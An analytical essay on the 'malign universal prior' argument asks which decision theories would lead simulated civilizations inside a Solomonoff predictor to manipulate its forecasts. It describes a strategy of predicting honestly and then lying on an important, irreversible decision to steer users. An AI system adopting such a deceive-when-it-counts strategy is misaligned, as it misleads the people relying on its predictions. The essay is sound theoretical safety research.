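# Which decision theory simulated civilizations need to manipulate a Solomonoff predictor

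## Solomonoff prediction, the manipulation argument and four decision theories

Solomonoff prediction, which goes back to work Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, is an idealized method for forecasting how a sequence of data will continue. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about where the data come from, discards the programs that get the data wrong, and gives more weight to the shorter programs that remain. Philosophers of science discuss it as a possible answer to what a reasoner should believe before seeing any evidence.

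In 2016 the computer scientist Paul Christiano drew attention to a way that Solomonoff prediction could be manipulated. Some short programs compute whole universes, and intelligent beings may arise in some of these, work out that their behaviour affects what the method predicts, and try to steer the predictions. Anyone who relied on the method would then be acting on predictions those beings had influenced. It is less clear whether the beings would make the effort. They would use up resources in their own universe for a benefit in another that they can neither see nor visit, and there may be no ordinary causal link between the two. Rival decision theories, which are accounts of which choice is rational given an agent's beliefs and aims, disagree about such cases.

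### The universal prior

Suppose that the data so far are a string of bits, x. A universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, reads a program p and writes out bits of its own. The universal prior assigns to x the number

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits and the sum runs over the programs whose output begins with x. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, adds a technical condition: a program counts only if no shorter opening part of it already produces x. Without the condition, the same program would count again with every possible string of useless bits on its end. Roughly speaking, M(x) is the chance that the computer would print x if someone fed it coin tosses instead of a program. Each program contributes a weight to the sum, and the weight halves with every extra bit of length.

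A Solomonoff predictor turns this prior into forecasts by conditioning on the data. After seeing a string x, it gives probability M(x1)/M(x) to the next bit being 1, where x1 is x followed by a 1. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, uses the data 0101 as an example. Suppose only two programs fit these data, with lengths invented here for illustration. One is 10 bits long and prints 01 over and over. The other is 13 bits long and prints 0101 followed by 1s forever. Their weights are 1/1024 and 1/8192, so M(0101) is 9/8192, and the predictor gives probability 8/9 to a 0 and 1/9 to a 1. If the next bit is 1, the first program is ruled out and the second program's share of the weight rises from 1/9 to 1.

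The real sum has infinitely many terms. Some programs also print nothing more after x, so the two continuations can add up to less than M(x), and a user who wants proper probabilities has to rescale them. The toy case still shows that a program only needs to be short compared with the other programs that have made no mistakes so far. After a long run of data, those programs may all be very long.

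A program's length also depends on the choice of computer, since a task that takes one instruction in one programming language may take a page in another, so there are many universal priors. Any two of them differ by at most a constant factor, and Neth explains that they almost surely converge as data accumulate. But Xu points out that the factor can be large. A universe that is complex under one user's prior may therefore be very simple under another's.

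The prior differs from anything a person could use in two further ways. First, M ignores running time. Schmidhuber (2002) regarded this as a defect, because data that are extremely hard to compute can still receive high probability, and proposed a measure based on the fastest way of computing the data instead. Ignoring running time lets programs that simulate whole universes count in the sum. To predict what a certain person will type next, a program could simulate the person's surroundings, the Earth, or the whole universe from its beginning. Simulating the universe takes vastly more computation, but that program may well be the shortest, because the universe probably started in a simpler state than the Earth is in now.

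The other property is that M is uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm can work out its value for an arbitrary string to any desired precision. Any real user therefore has to use an approximation, such as one that stops searching for programs after a fixed time. *Learning Universal Predictors* mentions two existing approximations, Schmidhuber's Speed Prior and Context Tree Weighting. A participant in the discussion under *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* doubts that a civilization could understand an uncomputable prior well enough to control it, which is a separate question discussed later.

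### The manipulation argument

Christiano's 2016 post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, starts from a user who points a camera at the world, conditions the universal prior on the recorded bits, and uses the predictions to make economically important decisions. Xu later filled in the argument with examples and estimates. The argument has five steps.

The manipulation argument begins with a short program that computes a universe. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Four bytes may be enough to state the rules, and eight to describe a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square. The program also needs an output channel, the part of the computed universe whose state it reads off as its output bits. Xu allows two bytes to specify one, which could be a single cell sampled at regular intervals.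 The estimate comes to roughly 16 bytes, with a plausible range of 10 to 1,000. The figure for the starting pattern is the least certain, since Xu presents it as a guess and offers no evidence that any pattern of that size leads to intelligent life. Even 1,000 bytes, however, is far less than the million or so that Xu thinks it would take to describe the situation of a user making an important decision with this particular prior.

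Next, a civilization arises. Evolution is simple enough that it may occur in many universes, and beings with goals tend to spread and gain control over their surroundings. The program's physics produces these beings without the program having to describe them, so they add nothing to its length.

In the third step, the civilization's scientists work out the basic laws of their physics, notice that a short program would generate them, and conclude that some versions of the universal prior give their universe a good deal of weight. Christiano told this part as a story in the comments on Cohen's *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*. A very old civilization finds that a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) with only 22 states describes its whole physics. It has also simulated astronomical numbers of other civilizations, and knows that perhaps one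 in a million of them uses something like Turing machines to define a universal prior. Its members don't find Turing machines especially natural or deep, so they take the fact that such a small one describes their world as a clue that they may exist inside somebody's prediction.

In the laborious fourth step, the civilization simulates the places where users consult such a prior, predicts what data those users will feed in, and writes accurate forecasts of the data into its likely output channels. It cannot observe which channel the program reads, but it can rank the candidates by simplicity. Xu suggests that in the Game of Life, a cell that was alive at the very start is easier to specify than most others, and that reporting a cell's state is simpler than reporting the opposite. The civilization can also write to many channels at once. Wherever it has guessed right, the program that contains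 it keeps matching the user's data while other programs fail, so that program's share of the weight grows.

The civilization's program competes mainly with the straightforward program that computes the user's own universe and reads the camera. That program has to single out one camera among everything that exists, which Christiano thought would take many bits to specify. If the civilization's program is 30 bits shorter, it starts with about a billion times the weight. The civilization can also choose its targets. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a version of the prior that favours a given civilization, and that about one decision in a thousand is important enough to be worth influencing. By targeting only those decisions in those universes, the civilization gains the equivalent of 30 to 40 bits over a program that makes no such selection. These numbers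 are rough, and much of the argument's strength depends on them.

Cohen doubts that the fourth step can work. In the usual formal model the output tape is write-only, so nothing that happens in the computed universe carries information about how the program produces its output. Cohen imagines a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could write a 0, write a 1 or do nothing. The inhabitants then face 3^80 possible rules and, however clever they are, have no grounds for preferring any of them. Christiano accepts that they never receive feedback, but replies that the competitor is in the same position. Few possible rules read off the bits of a particular camera, and more should pick up a signal built to be easy to find, such as a pattern of star-sized clumps of matter. This answers the objection as far as it goes, because the argument only needs the civilization to do better than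 the camera. Neither Cohen nor Christiano actually counts output rules, so the size of the advantage remains a matter of judgment.

Finally, the civilization distorts a prediction that matters. Suppose the user asks which program to write and run next. A civilization that by now holds most of the weight can answer with a program that serves its own ends, or even one that recreates its members in the user's universe. If the true data later contradict the false prediction, the civilization's program drops out, so it makes sense to save the lie for a decision that justifies losing that influence. Xu argues that a program which predicts honestly for a while and then lies need not be longer than one which stays honest, because the lie is not written in the program's text. It follows from what the inhabitants want and have worked out, so it adds no bits. In this debate, a prior is malign when agents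 inside the hypotheses control much of its weight on important predictions and use it for their own ends.

The manipulation argument assumes that someone in the computed universe decides to attempt the manipulation. Simulating other universes takes a great deal of computation that the civilization could use for things it values directly. In Christiano's story, the civilization keeps this use of resources as small as possible by either devoting a tiny fraction of its resources to the project or taking it up with a probability of only 1%. The second option loses about 7 bits of weight, since 1/100 is close to 2^(−7), and leaves 99% of possible histories free for other things. Cohen objects that agents who attach 1% of their concern to a project do not normally randomize and then act, 1% of the time, as if they cared about nothing else. Christiano answers that randomizing is one of the strategies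 open to them and that they will pick whichever gains the most influence. He is evaluating a policy across many possible histories, but some decision theories evaluate choices differently.

### What each theory holds fixed

The four decision theories all tell an agent to choose the option with the highest expected utility, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. They differ in which probabilities they use. To consider acting differently, an agent has to imagine a world in which it does so and decide which other facts would also differ. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) compares three of the theories on this basis.

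Evidential decision theory (EDT) holds fixed only what the agent has already observed. The agent supposes that it performs act a, updates all its other beliefs as it would on hearing the news, and looks at how good the news is. In the notation of Levinstein and Soares, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, the value of the act is

EDT: Σ P(s | a) u(a, s)

where s ranges over the possible states of the world and u is the utility of performing a in state s. Every correlation between the act and the world counts, whatever its source.

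Causal decision theory (CDT) holds fixed everything that the act does not cause. The formula changes in one place:

CDT: Σ P(s | do(a)) u(a, s)

The symbol do(a), from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that the agent sets its act to a, recalculates everything causally downstream of it, and holds the rest of the world fixed. The past therefore never changes in the calculation, and neither does anything in a place the act cannot reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* distinguishes CDT from EDT by how the probabilities of outcomes depend on the agent's options. In CDT, the dependence must be causal, not merely evidential.

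Functional decision theory (FDT) also sets a value by hand, but that value is the output of the agent's decision procedure, which FDT treats as a mathematical function. Anything that depends on that output changes with it, wherever it is in the world. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one shows 7336, the other almost certainly will too, because both are computing the same sum. This link is called logical dependence. FDT holds fixed only what doesn't depend on the agent's function, either causally or logically.

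A drawback of FDT is that it requires an agent to reason about impossibilities. A function's output is a matter of necessity, so an agent who asks what would happen if its function had returned something else is asking about something impossible, like 6288 and 1048 having a different sum. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning. They therefore assume that the agent already has a correct map of what depends logically on what, and they say that how to draw such a map may be the theory's largest open problem.

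Updateless decision theory (UDT) keeps the agent's prior, the beliefs it had before it observed anything, fixed and compares policies instead of single acts. A policy specifies what to do after each possible observation. In the procedure given in McAllister (2011), *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, the agent calculates the expected utility of every policy before any input arrives, chooses the best one, and then looks up what it prescribes for the input that comes. The idea goes back to Wei Dai (2009), *Towards a New Decision Theory*. Dai pictured an agent as a program that knows its own source code and views the world as a larger program that calls it as a subroutine. The consequences of returning a particular output then include its effects on every part of the larger program that calls the agent or runs a different but logically equivalent routine.

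Dai's first version did not update on observations but still chose acts one at a time, which could lead to bad choices. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives an example. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice between $10 and $20, but pays nothing if the agent would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. An agent that optimizes each choice separately may settle on $10 in both cases, because it expects that it would have chosen $10 had the coin landed the other way. An agent that chooses a single rule covering both outcomes always takes the $20. Below, UDT means the second version, which chooses the whole rule at once.

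### Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging

Philosophers have argued about these differences for decades, mostly over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that the agent would take only box B, and has left box B empty otherwise.

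An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence about the forecast, so it takes only box B. If it takes only box B, the million is 99% likely to be there, and the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If it takes both boxes, box B is 99% likely to be empty, and the expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

A CDT agent reasons that the boxes are already full or empty and that its choice cannot change that. If box B is full with probability p, taking only box B has an expected value of p × $1,000,000. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more for any p, so the agent takes both. The predictor usually predicts this and leaves box B empty, so the agent usually gets $1,000.

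An FDT agent calculates the same $990,000 and $11,000 as the EDT agent, but for a different reason. A reliable predictor must contain some accurate model of how the agent decides, so the agent's decision function in effect runs twice, once when the predictor makes its forecast and once when the agent chooses. If the function outputs "one box", that determines both the forecast and the choice. A UDT agent also one-boxes, because that is the better policy to have had from the start.

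EDT and FDT agree on Newcomb's problem. They disagree only when a choice is correlated with something that depends on neither the choice nor the procedure that produces it, as in a case Levinstein and Soares call XOR Blackmail. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and the homeowner will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and the homeowner will refuse. The letter arrives. An EDT agent pays, because paying is proof that there are no termites and refusing is proof that there are. CDT and FDT agents refuse, because neither the payment nor the procedure that leads to it affects whether there are termites. A UDT agent also refuses, because it evaluates policies from the standpoint it had before the letter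 arrived, and a policy of paying does not change the risk of termites but loses $1,000 whenever there are none.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009), posted on LessWrong, describes a problem that shows the strength of UDT. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict what people would do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. Omega now appears, explains all this, and says that the coin landed tails.

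An EDT agent conditions on what it has heard, so it compares losing $100 with losing nothing and refuses to pay. A CDT agent also refuses, because paying causes no benefit. But before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. A UDT agent uses this earlier calculation and pays. An FDT agent also pays, on the equation that Yudkowsky and Soares give, because it still counts the branches that its observation rules out. The observation only settles which input its function receives, and the function's answer to that input also determines what Omega does when the coin lands heads. For the same reason, they say that an FDT agent should leave the $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem even if both boxes are transparent and it can see the million.

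Whether CDT and EDT agents agree to pay Omega depends on when they are asked. According to the LessWrong reference page, a CDT agent will commit to paying if it can do so before Omega examines it, because its commitment then causes Omega's prediction. Once Omega has copied the agent, a commitment can no longer affect the prediction, so the agent refuses even if nobody has seen the coin. An EDT agent that believes its choice is correlated with the copy's will still agree at that stage, and refuses only after it learns how the coin fell. Both can still end up paying if they think they might be the copy inside Omega's simulation. That depends on their self-locating credence, the probability an agent gives to being one particular instance among several that share its experiences.

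UDT does not always pay Omega either. A commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused Omega. If q is the prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − q) and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000 × q, so refusing is better once q exceeds about 33%. An updateless agent therefore has to judge which beings are likely to exist and what they reward.

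A civilization in the position that Christiano describes has to do something similar. It is certain to lose the resources it spends on its output channels, and any gain would come in another universe and depend on how a user's predictor there makes its forecasts. The predictor may run the program that contains the civilization, or it may only reason about what such a civilization would do, as Newcomb's predictor reasons about the person choosing boxes. Which of the four theories should the civilization follow?

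## Causal influence when the predictor runs the civilization

A civilization that follows CDT considers only what its acts cause, so it will write to an output channel only if the writing has effects it cares about. It clearly could have such effects if the user's machine works by executing programs and comparing their output with the data, and one of these programs computes the civilization's universe. Everything the civilization does then happens inside the user's machine and can affect what the machine predicts and what the user does. The civilization can therefore find a reason to manipulate the prediction without considering the logical consequences of its choice.

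### From the civilization's act to the user's decision

In Xu's example, the Game of Life, a live cell corresponds to a 1 stored in the memory of the machine that runs the program. If the inhabitants build a device that keeps a certain cell alive, they also change an electrical charge in the user's world. The machine's later states are effects of that act, so CDT counts them. The program's text already determines what the inhabitants will do, but CDT still compares the effects of their choices, as it would for humans under deterministic physics.

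The act only has these effects if it takes place in the machine. Suppose the same universe also exists outside any computer. The civilization there makes the same choices as its copy but causes nothing in the user's world. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a similar dilemma, in which two people who reason identically sit in separate rooms. Each receives $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect, while a lone defector receives $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator nothing. A CDT agent defects, because its choice doesn't affect what happens in the other room. A CDT civilization certain that it lived outside the machine would save its resources for the same reason, even if it knew that its copy inside reasons exactly the same way.

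Next, the act has to change the program's output. The program reads only its output channel, so anything the inhabitants write elsewhere has no effect on the prediction. Physics may also prevent them from controlling a channel. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers a program that samples a cell at every clock tick, which may be too often for any device the inhabitants could build to set a cell to arbitrary values. Xu answers that the inhabitants can compute their forecasts slowly, broadcast them later at high speed, and choose the simplest channel they can physically control.

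The output then has to change the prediction. In the earlier example with the data 0101, the 13-bit program held 1/9 of the weight and printed a 1 next. If it had printed a 0, the probability of a 1 would have fallen from 1/9 to 0. In general, a program with a share s of the weight can change the probability of the next bit by at most s. A program that has made even one wrong forecast about the user's past data has no share left, so its output can't affect the prediction.

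John Wentworth argued in the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* that a large amount of data should remove the problem. Solomonoff prediction eventually does as well as the best program in any computable world, so agents inside the hypotheses can't have lasting influence. Wentworth added that this guarantee doesn't hold when the world depends on the predictor's output, as it does whenever a user acts on a prediction. Christiano replied that the agents could also limit their lies to important decisions on which the user gets no feedback. A causal civilization can succeed without lasting influence, because a single false forecast is enough if the user can't reverse the decision that follows from it.

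Finally, the prediction has to change the user's decision. It won't if the user would have done the same thing anyway or has other reasons to distrust the forecast. Xu points out that if everyone concluded that the universal prior was malign, nobody would use it to make decisions, so nobody would gain by manipulating it. A more cautious user could also use fine details of history to choose the universal computer that defines the prior. A civilization would then have to simulate that history very precisely to learn which version of the prior to target.

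### What the civilization must believe and want

A civilization that uses causal decision theory can expect to benefit from manipulating the predictor only if it has some credence that a user's machine is running it. How large that credence should be depends on how the civilization weighs the many programs that might contain it, which the next section covers.

The civilization also needs to care about what happens outside its own universe. The user's decision changes the user's world, so a civilization that cared only about its own planets would gain nothing by influencing that decision. Christiano imagined inhabitants who value something like human flourishing wherever it occurs, and who would therefore give up resources to get more of it in a universe they will never see.

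Cohen suggested a more selfish motive, survival. Some civilizations may believe that their world will stop running if it outputs a wrong bit, and Cohen guessed that 31 out of every 32 civilizations that tried to influence their output would do so for this reason. This motive gives a civilization a reason to keep matching the user's data indefinitely but no reason to lie, so it poses no threat to the user.

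The last requirement is an output channel that the past has not already settled. CDT holds the past fixed, including every bit the program has printed so far. If the program began reading a cell at the first tick, its early output would be whatever the physics produced before life existed. That output would almost certainly differ from the user's data, so the program would have lost its weight long before anyone inside it could act.

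The civilization therefore has to look for channels that open late. Xu notes that these need not be much more complex than channels that open at once, because some very large numbers are easy to specify. A typical number around 10^100 takes about 332 bits to write in binary, but 10^100 itself takes only a few symbols. Christiano also mentions channels that produce output only under conditions that have never occurred naturally, such as an unprecedented high-energy physics experiment. A civilization could choose when to create those conditions.

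### How much it would spend

These requirements can be combined into a rough condition. A causal civilization should spend a fraction c of its resources on an output channel if

q × r × w × V > c

Here q is the civilization's credence that a user's machine is running it, and r is the chance, given that a machine is running it, that the program reads the channel the civilization controls. If both hold, w is the resulting shift in the probability that the user decides as the civilization wants. V is the value of that decision to the civilization. Both V and c are fractions of the value of the civilization's own resources, so V = 1 means that success would be worth as much as everything it has.

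Suppose, to invent some numbers, that the civilization gives one chance in a thousand to being inside a user's machine and one in a million to having found the right channel. Success would raise the chance of the desired decision by ten percentage points, and the decision is worth as much as all its resources. Then

10^−3 × 10^−6 × 0.1 × 1 = 10^−10

and it should be willing to spend up to one part in ten billion of what it has. For an economy that produces $100 trillion a year, roughly the size of the present world economy, this is $10,000 a year, which would not pay for simulating anybody's universe. For a civilization that controls a galaxy of 100 billion stars, it is the output of ten stars.

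The size of the civilization matters because much of the work is the same whatever its size. Xu observes that a civilization only has to work out once which universes contain users and what data they will feed in, and can then apply the results to many universes. This takes more resources if the users' data depend on precise historical details, which only a precise simulation would reproduce. The condition may limit a small civilization to fewer resources than the project requires, while a much larger one with the same beliefs and values goes ahead.

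The result is also very sensitive to its inputs, because an error in any factor changes the answer by the same factor. If q were 10^−30 instead of 10^−3, the civilization could justify using about 20 tonnes of its galaxy's matter. On the other hand, V may be much greater than 1. A machine able to run the civilization's whole universe probably belongs to a universe with far more resources, and a civilization whose values have no upper limit might value those resources highly.

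Christiano's story fits this condition well in one respect, because the inhabitants invest only a tiny fraction of their resources. They are so numerous and have so much time that this still amounts to something like a billion billion years of work. His other way of saving resources, taking up the project with a probability of only 1%, makes less sense for a causal civilization. It divides both the expected resource use and the expected benefit by 100, so it can't turn a bad investment into a good one.

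Christiano defends the coin toss by arguing that influence doesn't grow in proportion to weight. If civilizations together have 1,000 times the weight of the honest program, they control about 99.9% of the prediction, and halving their weight leaves them with 99.8%. But this calculation covers a whole population of programs, and each causal civilization controls only the one that contains it. If the others already dominate the prediction, a civilization's contribution to w is close to zero, and it should keep its resources. It may have to act with certainty, instead of tossing a coin, if the others are doing nothing.

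### The simulated chooser in Newcomb's problem

The argument that causal reasoning is enough has a close parallel in the literature on Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent takes both boxes because it assumes it is standing in front of them. But the predictor may have made its forecast by simulating the agent, and the simulated agent would have the same thoughts, including that one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), calls this the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him. He thinks a reliable predictor would need a simulation detailed enough to count as a second copy of the person. Someone deciding between the boxes could therefore be the simulation, whose choice affects the predictor "in an ordinary, causal way".

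*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) credits earlier versions of the argument to Aaronson in 2005, the statistician Radford Neal in 2006 and Jessica Taylor in 2016. The philosopher David Lewis came close in 1979, when he described simulation as the ideal method of prediction and imagined a replica of himself in a replica of his predicament, but he doesn't seem to have considered that he might be the replica.

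The most detailed version is Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. Suppose the agent gives equal credence to being the real participant and being the simulation, and wants the real participant to have the money in either case. If it is real, taking one box instead of two costs $1,000. If it is the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. The expected advantage of taking one box is

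0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

so CDT recommends it. The agent doesn't need to be anywhere near 50% confident, because one-boxing comes out ahead as soon as its credence in being the simulation exceeds 1 in 1,001. The civilization's calculation has the same form, except that it pays the cost of writing to the channel whether or not a user's machine is running it, while a simulated chooser gives up nothing.

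The argument depends on the simulated agent caring about the real one. Neal accepts that a simulation with no such concern would gain nothing from filling the box. It would choose as if it were real and, following CDT, take both boxes. But he finds this indifference bizarre and possibly incoherent. A person changes from minute to minute, so an agent that didn't care about someone almost identical to itself would have no reason to care about its own future self either. This is a reasonable defence of one-boxing, but it doesn't extend to the civilization, which needs much broader concern than the simulated agent does because the user is a stranger in another universe.

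Neal also discusses whether such a simulation is possible. Nobody can measure a human brain precisely enough today, and quantum physics rules out copying its exact state without disturbing it. These problems are much weaker for the civilization, because the program already describes its universe completely. A user's machine doesn't have to scan anything, and any machine that runs the program correctly will produce the same history. Neal similarly notes that a predictor could exactly duplicate AI participants that run on digital computers.

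Another objection is that a simulation might behave like a person without being conscious. Anyone who held this view and knew themselves to be conscious could conclude that they were not the simulation, and Neal thinks they should then take both boxes. Likewise, if the civilization were certain that computation can't produce experience, its q would be zero. A further objection is that the simulated version isn't Newcomb's problem, since the puzzle tells participants that the boxes are already full or empty, and a person who may be the simulation can't be sure of that. Neal treats this as a question of how to define the puzzle. The objection gives a civilization no reason to ignore effects that its acts may have.

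Cooper and colleagues consider a less reliable predictor. It tosses a coin, simulates the agent only on tails, and fills box B at random on heads, so it is right 75% of the time. Two standard ways of assigning self-locating credence give the agent a 1/4 or a 1/3 chance of being the simulation. The advantage of taking one box is then $249,250 or about $332,667, so the agent takes one box either way. A civilization's q, however, could be small enough that the choice of method determines whether it spends anything.

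### Agreement between causal reasoning and the best policy

When the predictor runs real copies, CDT can endorse the same choice as a theory that evaluates whole policies. In Neal's example, each of the two instances sees a causal benefit of $499,500 from taking one box. These benefits add up to $999,000, the full difference between the policies of taking one box and taking both.

Cooper and colleagues build on a general result that Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published in 1997. It covers cases where everything that depends on the agent's choice is an exact copy of the agent. If a CDT agent in such a case gives each position it might occupy a credence proportional to the expected number of copies there, it can always follow the policy that is best in advance without wanting to deviate.

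Suppose that N users' machines run the civilization's program, that one further instance exists outside any machine, and that each user's decision has a separate value V. If the civilization spreads its credence evenly over the N + 1 instances, it assigns probability N/(N + 1) to being in a machine and values spending at N/(N + 1) × r × w × V − c. If every instance follows a policy of spending, the total value is N × r × w × V − (N + 1) × c. This total is N + 1 times the first value, so if one is positive the other is too. UDT would therefore give the civilization no additional reason to spend in this case.

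This agreement has a limit, because a CDT agent may also settle on a much worse policy. Neal considers a predictor that runs three simulations and follows the majority. If all the instances are certain to take one box, no single simulation can change the majority, so a CDT agent would do better to take both. Neal finds a stable solution in which each instance takes one box with a probability of about 0.99983 and earns, on average, eight cents more than $1,000,000. But it is also stable for every instance to take both boxes with certainty, because no single simulation can change that majority either. Each instance then has a causal reason to keep taking both, and the real participant gets $1,000.

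Cooper and colleagues find the same pattern in an example with identical twins who have robbed a bank. The best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88, but CDT also permits defecting with certainty. Civilizations could have the same problem. If shifting a prediction took several programs and each civilization expected the others to do nothing, w would be close to zero for all of them, and none would spend anything, even if a policy of spending would have benefited them all.

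### The program has to run far enough

The inhabitants can causally influence a user's decision only if a machine runs their program long enough for life to evolve and for them to work out their physics, study the users' worlds and write their forecasts. If the machine stops before then, the inhabitants never act, so the user's decision cannot depend on what they do.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* discusses a computable stand-in for the universal prior that considers only programs of some finite length N and runs each for at most T steps. Compared with any sufficiently fast and short program, it makes at most as many extra errors as that program's complexity in bits, which is a form of the usual guarantee. If T is too small for a civilization to appear, a user could therefore still have a reasonably good predictor. Xu thinks priors that penalize running time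 might reduce the danger for the same reason, although very fast inhabitants of a simulated universe could still manipulate the predictor.

The predictor would need an enormous amount of computation. Xu roughly estimated that a Game of Life universe with intelligent inhabitants could be specified in 16 bytes, or 128 bits. There are about 3.4 × 10^38 strings of that length. A supercomputer that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about ten trillion years to run each of them for a single step, and a civilization would need vastly more steps. A user might find the right program without trying every string, but would still have to run it. In the comments on *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Christiano remarked that a user whose predictor finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than the user is using the available computing power very poorly.

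These difficulties don't reduce q to zero, because a civilization can't rule out users in universes with far more computing power, or with physics that lets users obtain exact values of an uncomputable prior. But even exact values may not give the civilization causal influence, since a device that returned M(x) without running any programs would contain no events corresponding to the civilization's acts. A commenter on *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* makes the related point that such arguments depend heavily on how the user is assumed to access the prior and on what kind of approximation is used in its place.

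Newcomb's problem has the same limit. Neal describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, where a predictor that is right 80% of the time may rely on church membership lists or library records. Such a predictor contains no copy of the participant, so the participant can't be a simulated copy, and Neal concludes that taking both boxes is rational. Cooper and colleagues note that if the prediction depends on a person's DNA, CDT would not recommend even committing in advance to one box at any time after the person's birth.

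A user's predictor may work similarly. Vanessa Kosoy, replying to Christiano's remark about wasted computing power, wrote that the predictor infers what the attackers would do by reasoning about them, without literally simulating them. If every user's predictor works this way, a causal civilization has no reason to spend anything on its output channels.

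## How a civilization weighs the many programs that might contain it

A predictor that runs programs may well run the same civilization in several of them. Many programs share the same physics and starting pattern but read different output channels. In the Game of Life, one program might sample a corner cell of the starting pattern while another samples the cell next to it. The output has no effect on the computed universe, so events inside these programs are identical. The inhabitants can't tell which program they are in, and they make the same decision in all of them.

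### One string or one machine

Cohen and Christiano disagreed in 2021 about how the inhabitants should reason. Cohen had asked what they could know about the output of the Turing machine they live in. Christiano replied that they live in infinitely many machines that produce output in different ways, so they care about a string rather than about "their" Turing machine. If the user's data so far are x and the inhabitants want the user to predict a 1, they want the total weight behind x1 to exceed that behind x0. They therefore act so that some of the machines containing them print x1, and it doesn't matter which ones.

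Cohen accepted that the same inhabitants appear in many machines but thought they could reach the same answer in another way. They could suppose that there is a fact about which machine they live in, use the same prior to assign a credence to each candidate, and work out how likely "their" machine is to print the desired output after each possible action. Cohen argued that if no action changes this probability, then no action changes the output's probability under the universal prior either.

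Neither Christiano nor Cohen mentioned a decision theory at this point, but Christiano's inhabitants reason much as UDT recommends. They treat their behaviour as a single rule that operates in every program containing them and judge the rule by its total effect, without trying to narrow down which program they are in. Cohen's inhabitants resemble CDT agents who are unsure of their location. They first assign a credence to being in each program, then consider what an act would do in each one. They hold fixed what their copies do elsewhere, because an act in one program has no causal effect on another.

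Cohen is right about the probabilities. If a civilization's credences are proportional to the machines' weights, the probability that "its" machine prints a certain output is the total weight of the machines that contain the civilization and print that output, divided by the total weight of all the machines that contain it. But a decision also depends on what the civilization gives up by acting and how far the act shifts the user's prediction, and Cohen's argument covers neither.

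### A test with three programs

Suppose three programs contain the same civilization. They hold 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16 of the predictor's total weight, and programs without the civilization hold the other 3/4. Only the program with weight 1/8 reads a channel that the civilization can control. Every instance of the civilization loses value c by writing to the channel, including those where nothing reads it. Raising the probability of the desired prediction from 0 to 1 would be worth 1, and smaller increases are worth proportionately less.

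The predictor might draw one program at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, run it and use its output as the forecast. A policy of writing then succeeds with probability 1/8. The civilization exists with probability 1/4, so the expected loss from writing is c/4, and the policy is worthwhile if c is below 1/2. A CDT civilization that finds itself existing gives credence 1/2 to being in the heaviest program. Writing is worth 1/2 − c to it, so it also writes if c is below 1/2.

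This agreement requires the civilization's credence in each program to match the chance that the predictor drew it. Standard methods of self-location all give this result, because at most one instance ever exists. A civilization that gave each program a credence of 1/3 because it couldn't tell them apart would stop writing once c reached 1/3 and would miss some worthwhile opportunities.

Now suppose the predictor runs all three programs once and mixes their outputs by weight. A policy of writing shifts the prediction by 1/8 and costs 3c, so it is worthwhile if c is below 1/24. A CDT civilization with equal credences has a 1/3 chance of being in the program where its act shifts the prediction by 1/8. Its expected shift is 1/3 × 1/8 = 1/24, so writing is worthwhile for it under the same condition.

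If the civilization's credences follow the weights instead, it gives 1/2 to being in the heaviest program and acts whenever c is below 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16. This counts the weight twice, in the credence and in the effect. If c is 0.05 per instance, the civilization would write in all three programs and give up 0.15 in total to gain only 0.125.

Weighted credences would give the right answer for a civilization with unusual values, one that cared half as much about a loss in either lighter program as about a loss in the heaviest one. The policy would then be worth 1/8 − 2c, and the limit on c would be 1/16. But the machine runs each program once, so the civilization would need a reason to think its losses matter less in a program with a longer text.

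The agreement in the other cases follows from extending the earlier calculation for several users' machines to programs with different effects. Let nᵢ be the expected number of instances in program i, N their total, and gᵢ the shift that one instance causes by writing there. If credences are proportional to the expected number of instances, a causal civilization values writing at

Σ (nᵢ/N)(gᵢ − c) = (G − Nc)/N

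where G = Σ nᵢgᵢ is the total expected shift. A policy of writing is worth G − Nc, which has the same sign. Both methods therefore stop at c = G/N, provided that the effects of different instances simply add up.

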